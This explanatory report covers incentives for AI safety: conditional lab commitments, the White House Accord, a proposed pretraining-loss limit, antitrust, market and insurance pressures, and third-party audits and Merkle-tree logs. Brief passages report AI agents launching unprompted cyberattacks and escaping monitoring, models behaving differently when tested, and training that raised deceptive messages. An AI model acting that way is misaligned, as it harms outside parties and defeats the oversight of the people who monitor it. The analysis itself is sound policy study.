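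Anthropic had long reserved a similar right. In February 2026 it went further and split its policy in two: plans that it will carry out whatever others do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do depending on its rivals:

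| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| There is strong evidence that every rival at that level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
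| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation in a multipolar trap. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but doesn't promise to. The condition in the second row is also hard to meet, because it requires good evidence about every serious competitor.

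These clauses are easier to defend than they look. In the five-firm example, a firm that complies while the other four skip ends at −8, compared with −6 if it skips too. A firm that promised to accept that loss might break the promise in the first hard year. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain promises the company won't keep. A conditional promise can even help if the firms are in an assurance game, since each can offer restraint in return for the others' restraint.

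This is risky because the company itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it gains by deciding that they aren't. If several frameworks contain such a clause, one company's lapse, or the suspicion of one, could loosen them all. GovAI fears that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The texts also change often. Anthropic revised the new version four times between February and July. One revision gave an outside trust the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Another narrowed the threshold for automated research so that AI tools that merely keep progress from slowing don't meet it. Anthropic still listed the July text as current in December.

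California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal compliance. Any promises in their voluntary frameworks that go beyond the law are therefore probably still easy to withdraw.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the White House

The effort to slow down together began with the unprompted cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was concerned about the incident and about early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own framework.

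Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring in reinforcement learning for its most capable models, which takes about 20% more compute. This is a rare figure for how much a firm might save by skipping a safety step. OpenAI also said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with guidelines for the safety documentation it wants to see before any frontier reinforcement learning continues, but the full framework was still unfinished.

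On 12 September Amodei published his three-step plan: embedded evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how AI might deceive people or escape control. Today's models show such behaviour, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study it.

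The heads of the main rivals were sympathetic. Altman promised embedded evaluators too, Musk also favoured slowing down, and Hassabis had backed a conditional pause in January. These statements did not settle how much each company would slow down or how the others would know.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The two-page text describes four layers of control:

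1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking that nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The accord creates no new legal duties and states no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On 3 December, the White House added deadlines. It said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets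 deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Every US nuclear operator | Members of the main US trade association | Six US companies |
| Who checks | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Each company itself | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| Cost of falling short | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, and a regulator that can close the plant | Almost none | None stated |
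| Do members compete? | Hardly at all at first | Yes | Fiercely |

On paper, the accord has better checks than the early Responsible Care, but its penalties are just as weak. The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 give some indication of what may follow. Sixteen companies had signed by the following year. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies' public disclosures about how they had kept these commitments. The average score was just over half of the possible points, and only 17% on protecting model weights from theft. Companies may be doing more than they disclose, especially on security, but outsiders can't rely on undisclosed work.

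Companies have also acted alone. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the pause was for six weeks and that Amodei might extend it in January. This was a real sacrifice in a close race, and it wasn't a response to a rival's promise. But delaying a release doesn't by itself slow training, and a company can keep using the model internally to develop the next one.

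### A shared limit on pretraining loss

To slow down together, companies need something to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as mathematics and programming and is rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage, so lower is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 0.7 means *p* was typically about 50%.

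Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's test, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI meets a concrete goal, such as having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on pretraining loss would also catch progress from better algorithms. Companies would have to agree on the limit well before they reached it, because loss has lately been falling fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI about eleven months at the old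 rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

Comparing loss between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69 per token, although its prediction is no better. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's test uses its own private code.

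Anthropic replied on 4 December in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes them.

A limit based on loss has two problems. First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and would have reached the limit sooner, yet it scored only 137 to o3's 149. Second, a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost.

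The third drawback is leakage. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

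Kaplan would therefore also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is fairly close to Pachocki's proposal for limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's extra measures can also be unreliable, because a company could avoid training a model on the skills a test covers, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

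The history of OpenAI's models supports both men. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in that period. Loss has dropped sharply since GPT-5.3, and a limit would now catch much more of the progress.

Pachocki admits that publishing the curves also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But regular publication could eventually help companies verify that a rival has slowed down.

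### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agreed to delay better models, their customers would have to wait and might pay more, much as they would under a cartel. Arguing that such an agreement serves a good cause is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Competitors can also use cooperation to avoid improving safety. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to conspire to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting the accusation.

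Amodei calls some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants government support for them. Altman thinks companies don't need to wait for that support and hopes they can agree on common limits. He argues that discussing loss would help fulfill the accord's promise to set shared standards. In a later post, Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They argued that a company can lose ground if it holds back alone, and that common rules would prevent this.

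Competition law treats some kinds of cooperation more strictly than others. Companies can usually share safety research and develop common tests, as members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) have done for decades. A company can announce a limit for itself, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that laboratories could adopt individually. A joint promise to train more slowly or release later is much riskier, and a court may infer a secret agreement from companies' behaviour.

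The government could reduce the antitrust risk. The Justice Department gives companies its opinion on planned cooperation, and the Defense Production Act protects participants in some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. In 2020 the government used that law to let companies coordinate pandemic supplies. A president's signature on the White House Accord does not by itself provide such protection.

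Critics including Gomez, Karpf, and Hanley and Rao object to the substance of the plan as well as its legality. They suspect that the companies are forming a cartel, or that a firm wants to choose its own evaluator. Higher profits wouldn't prove that the companies were forming a cartel, because any cure for a trap makes its members better off. In the five-firm example, an agreement to comply raises every firm's payoff from −6 to 0. Stronger evidence would be an agreement that shut out new competitors, fixed prices or lasted after the danger had passed. The objection about evaluators is harder to answer while companies select and pay their own. A government agency could appoint them instead, but that would no longer be self-regulation.

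The Trump administration objects that slowing down American companies would help China overtake them. No Chinese developer signed the accord. Amodei shares the concern, which is why he wants to keep export controls while companies slow down. How serious the risk is depends on how long the delay lasts compared with the American lead. Chinese developers are some months behind, so a six-week pause would use up only part of the lead. A limit on loss with no end date could use up all of it unless Chinese developers accepted the limit too.

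## Punishment by customers, investors and insurers

A company that breaks a pledge can lose money even if no law enforces it, because customers may leave, investors may sell their shares and insurers may raise their prices. But each group responds mainly to its own losses. A driver notices when an engine breaks down but may never notice that it pollutes the air. Market pressure therefore produces the restraint society wants only to the extent that buyers can see the harm and suffer from it themselves.

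### When a good name is worth more than cheating

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces only if the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth more than the one-time gain. A firm that sells at cost has no such profit to lose, so it always cheats. Honest firms therefore need to charge somewhat more than cost, and the extra is a premium for trust.

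Suppose a trusted firm earns a premium of 2 each period and values next period's money at 0.9 of this period's. If it cheats and every customer leaves for good, it loses 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. A one-time gain of 15 from cheating doesn't pay. The result changes quickly if customers are less observant or the market may not last:

| Situation | Expected loss from cheating | Premium needed to deter a gain of 15 |
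|---|---|---|
| Buyers always find out | 18 | 1.7 |
| Buyers find out half the time | 9 | 3.3 |
| The market has a 20% chance of ending each period | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Both of these problems | 2.6 | 11.7 |

With a premium of 2, cheating is profitable in every row except the top one. A race that one company may soon win permanently has the same effect as a market that may end.

Klein and Leffler assume that customers tell each other everything at no cost. They note that the premium has to be higher if new customers haven't heard of the cheating or old ones forget it. They also explain how the premium can survive when new firms are free to enter the market. Firms spend it on things such as advertising, which would be worthless to them if they lost their good name, and customers can see that these firms have something to lose.

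George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars, is about markets where buyers can't judge quality before they pay. Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half $4,000, and the owners of good cars want at least $8,000. A buyer who can't tell the cars apart will offer no more than the average, $7,000. The owners of good cars then keep them, buyers realise only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $4,000.

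Much of AI safety is hidden from customers in the same way. They can tell within days whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer protected the weights from thieves or monitored the model during training, so a developer that pays for these precautions can't easily charge more. Even customers who knew a precaution was missing might not mind if the danger fell mostly on other people.

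### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from an audience that judges them only by their messages. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay truthful.

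Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. It compared two messages at a time, gave each person's thoughts and chose a favourite. El and Zou then trained the writers on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the writers also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. Finally, GPT-4o checked new messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, where the gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50%:

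| Task and model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch whose description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Bad content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across all the measures, models and training methods. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts.

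The relative increases make the absolute changes sound larger than they are. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience members. When they used age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies, populism and misleading sales pitches still increased, by 19% and 18% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

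Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's description to the untrained one's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But neither they nor the simulated customers ever received the product, so they couldn't discover a lie and stop buying. The experiment leaves out this mechanism, which Klein and Leffler rely on, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. The comparison with an untrained model also can't separate the effect of training to please an audience from the effect of further training in general. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, which suggests that competition for buyers may not explain all of the increase.

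### What investors punish

Economists estimate the cost of a lost reputation from share prices. They measure how far a company's shares fall relative to the market when news of an offence breaks, then subtract fines, damages and cleanup costs from the loss in value. The remainder is what investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers or lenders trust it less.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this method to American companies that broke environmental laws. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. The study measured returns over two days around the first press report. Shares fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties. Investors apparently expected the company to pay its fine and carry on as before. The study could document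 the fines in only 148 cases, so the comparison is rougher than the sample size suggests. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In newer data, share prices fell less, and the study again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in 1993 that lost reputation made up most of the cost to companies accused of fraud. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) studied British financial firms that regulators had punished. The firms' reputational losses averaged almost nine times the fines, but they appeared only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, not outsiders.

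The proxy argument predicts this. Customers who read that a bank cheats its clients have a reason to leave, but they may have no reason to stop buying from a factory that poisons a distant river. An AI company that leaked its customers' data could therefore expect a heavy penalty from the market. If its model helped a stranger attack a hospital, the company might lose little beyond what a court made it pay.

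Investors can also punish a company for falling behind. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its new chatbot, Bard, giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. Investors sold partly because the product was unreliable and partly because they worried that Microsoft was overtaking Google in AI. A company can relieve the second worry by releasing its next model sooner.

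### Volkswagen's customers

Volkswagen's shares fell by about 20% on the first trading day after regulators announced that the company had cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars, and by another 17% the next day. The two falls reduced its market value by roughly €25 billion. By 2020 the company had spent more than €30 billion on fines, settlements and buying back cars, so legal costs alone could account for the whole loss.

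Most of Volkswagen's customers stayed. The group sold a record 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, the first full year after the announcement, according to Euronews' *Toyota loses out to Volkswagen as world's top carmaker* (2017). This was 3.8% more than in 2015 and enough to overtake Toyota. Sales rose 12.2% in China and 4% in Europe, where the cars' exhaust had done much of its harm. In the United States, sales of the Volkswagen brand fell by about 8%, but the company had also stopped selling new diesels there.

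The used-car market reacted more. *Product-Harm Crises and Spillover Effects* (Che, Katayama and Lee, 2023) examined 49,497 American eBay auctions from November 2014 to August 2016, comparing Volkswagens that complied with the rules with similar cars from other makers, before and after the announcement. Winning bids fell by 14% for Volkswagen's older diesels and by 9% for its petrol cars. The number of bidders and cars on sale hardly changed, so buyers were probably just willing to pay less. *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market* (Ater and Yoseph) found that sales of the affected Volkswagens in Israel fell by 18% and their resale prices by 6%. These losses fell first on Volkswagen owners, and affected the company only if lower resale values made its new cars less attractive.

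Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal also reduced US sales of other German makes (BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart) by roughly 105,000 cars in total, mainly because buyers thought less of German engineering. BMW lost sales even though its car had mostly stayed within the emissions limit in the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. Che and colleagues found little sign of such an effect on other makers' used cars, so buyers of new and used cars may have reacted differently.

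When customers punish a whole group of firms for what one member did, each member has a reason to watch the others, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But group punishment also reduces what a firm gains from being honest. If one AI company's accident turned the public against all AI companies, the careful ones would lose customers too.

### Leaving ChatGPT

The best-measured case of customers switching AI companies over ethics came in early 2026, after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its limits on military use. OpenAI replaced Anthropic in a deal worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. The day after OpenAI announced the deal, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate, downloads fell by 13%, and one-star reviews rose by 775%, according to figures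 from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. On 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store.

Advertising explains part of Claude's rise. Sensor Tower (2026) ranked it 124th on 28 January. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* reports that it was 42nd just before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT, and that it stayed in the top ten afterwards. If that is right, Claude had made most of its climb before the dispute came to a head. But Sensor Tower also reports a rise of more than 20 places in the last week of February, which conflicts with a steady place in the top ten and would mean the dispute explains more of the rise.

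An app's chart position mainly reflects new downloads, and ChatGPT fell only to second place. The jump in uninstalls is hard to interpret without knowing how many people normally delete the app in a day. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Still, the protest may have influenced OpenAI. Within days, Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal and said it would add explicit language against domestic surveillance.

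The Pentagon, also a customer, punished Anthropic for its restraint. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 830,000 extra subscribers for a year to replace $200 million. The dispute was also unusually easy to understand. Nobody seems to have measured a similar shift after the Hugging Face incident that summer, although unmonitored agents attacking another company are arguably a clearer safety failure.

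### Can competition raise standards?

Amodei believes that a company can use competition to raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that competition also pushes standards down, and that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field.

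In the five-firm example, skipping a safety step brings a firm a net gain of 2, so a firm would stop skipping if taking the step attracted recruits worth at least 2 to it. Recruits can also judge hidden quality better than customers can, because they know the technology and have friends inside the companies.

Amodei offers no figures. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. This supports the idea that Anthropic attracts talent, but engineers may also have wanted shares in a fast-growing company. What rivals did afterwards is easier to check:

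| Anthropic's practice | What happened next | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework in September 2023 | OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024 | The British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit |
| Promised embedded evaluators in September 2026 | OpenAI promised them too | The Hugging Face incident and the staff petition |
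| Refused two military uses in early 2026 | OpenAI took the contract, then promised clearer limits | The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and some users protested |
| Promised not to train or release models without specified safeguards | OpenAI reserved the right to relax its rules if a rival did, and Anthropic later made much of its own promise conditional | Closer competition |

Rivals seem to copy Anthropic quickly. But in each case they had another reason to act, so it's hard to tell how much recruits or customers influenced them. They have also been more willing to copy documents and promises than to give up revenue or time. The last row is the most serious problem for Amodei's theory, because Anthropic, which was supposed to raise the others' standards, decided that it couldn't keep its strictest promise alone. The race to the top probably works best for practices that earn a company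 goodwill worth more than what it gives up to adopt them.

### Insurance as a price on risk

An insurer can put a price on a danger before anyone is hurt. If a company has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, a fair annual premium is $5 million plus the insurer's costs. If a safety measure cuts the chance to 1%, the premium should fall by $4 million a year, which gives the company a reason to adopt the measure if it costs less than that. The insurer also has a reason to check how safely the company operates. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured at a time when boilers often exploded.

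Other insurers do much less. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. Insurance can even encourage carelessness, because an insured company loses less of its own money in an accident. Insurers can prevent this only by tying the price closely to the company's conduct, which is difficult to do for AI.

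Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses. AI has produced few large claims so far, and losses from last year's models may be a poor guide to losses from this year's. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for these records. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess risks over the next five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. On average, they estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An insurer who took that figure literally would have to charge about $4.7 billion a year for $100 billion of cover. Saeri and colleagues warn that such numbers are summaries of beliefs, not measured frequencies.

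Companies also buy liability insurance only for harm they might have to pay for, so it doesn't cover untraceable attacks or any damage beyond the value of their assets.

AI losses may not be independent, and this is the hardest problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and very rarely more than $200 million. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw would hit them all, the average is unchanged, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion.

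Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Some specialists have instead begun to insure AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard.

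Insurance for AI developers themselves is scarce. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance against AI risks, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

One proposed solution is a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers. They understand the technology better than an outside insurer does, and each would have a reason to demand precautions from the others because it would share their losses. American nuclear operators already share losses this way. After a major accident, a levy on their reactors, of which there are about 95, can raise roughly $15 billion. Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match that.

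Five members are too few to spread the risk well, though, and each would be insuring its fiercest competitors. Members might refuse to show inspectors their methods, or judge each other leniently to keep everyone's premiums down. They could also set high premiums to keep newcomers out. The nuclear operators had few such conflicts when they began because they hardly competed.

A careless developer could also refuse to join. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) therefore proposes, again following the nuclear model, that frontier developers be required to carry insurance and be held liable for AI catastrophes, up to a limit, even if they were not negligent. For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge developers a yearly fee based on how dangerous experts think their work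 is. Developers could lower the fee by becoming safer, so they would have a reason to prevent even disasters that might leave nobody to collect compensation. The experts would include the developers' own staff, who would gain from low estimates, so the scheme relies on a scoring method meant to reward honest answers.

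## Outside auditors and tamper-evident logs

Like Trout's proposed fee on AI developers, most of the other tools depend on information from people who could gain by distorting it. The two main safeguards against this are inspections by outsiders and company records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has required many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the factory and the state regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose its licence for false reports. But while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to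 $300), so auditors charging that little can't have taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

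- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

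Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. That system's auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure.

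Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed 29% of readings. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms signing up. Some false reporting remained, since auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

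A survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the reformed system polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. Honest audits would probably have achieved less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

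The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work, even with some rechecking. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Even if engineers recheck only 20% of readings, picked independently, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance that at least one is measured again. One mismatch proves little, because pollution changes from day to day, but repeated errors in the plants' favour are hard to explain innocently.

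The auditors' fee was about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420) higher than the average that plants in the old system said they paid, not counting the cost of the engineers' rechecks.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Auditors are on site only during visits, and Gujarat's plant operators knew the dates of the ordinary visits in advance. A continuous record can cover the time between visits, provided the company can't rewrite it before the next one. A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes to a record, though it doesn't prevent them.

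It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code of fixed length, 32 bytes in the most common version. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A log with eight entries then works like this:

1. The operator hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
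2. It joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result, then does the same for 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Four hashes remain.
3. It combines these in pairs too, leaving one hash that covers entries 1 to 4 and one that covers entries 5 to 8.
4. It combines those two into a single hash, called the root.
5. It signs and dates the root and publishes it, so that many people can keep a copy.

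This structure is a Merkle tree. If the operator later changes entry 3, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash above it. The new root won't match the one that other people saved.

The operator can also prove that entry 3 is in the log without revealing the other entries. It hands over entry 3 and the hashes of entry 4, of the pair 1 and 2, and of the group 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the other hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012) calls the supplied hashes an audit path. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the path, so a log with about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

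A similar check shows that the operator has only added entries since the last root. If the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today, yesterday's root is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4 in today's tree. The operator supplies the hash for entries 5 to 8, and the checker combines the two to see whether they produce today's root.

### Policing web certificates

The largest working example protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority puts every site's users at risk. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone used one to intercept the connections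 of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. Google found out after an Iranian user asked about a strange browser warning.

In *Certificate Transparency* (2013), Laurie, Langley and Kasper proposed public logs that would let anyone audit certificate authorities. An authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate soon. The site shows the timestamp to the browser. Site owners and researchers search the logs for wrongly issued certificates.

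*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the internet standards body IETF, says browsers should refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, so that authorities have to take part. Chrome and Safari began doing this for new certificates in 2018. According to another IETF document, the rules often require timestamps from two or more logs, so a single dishonest log isn't enough to hide a certificate.

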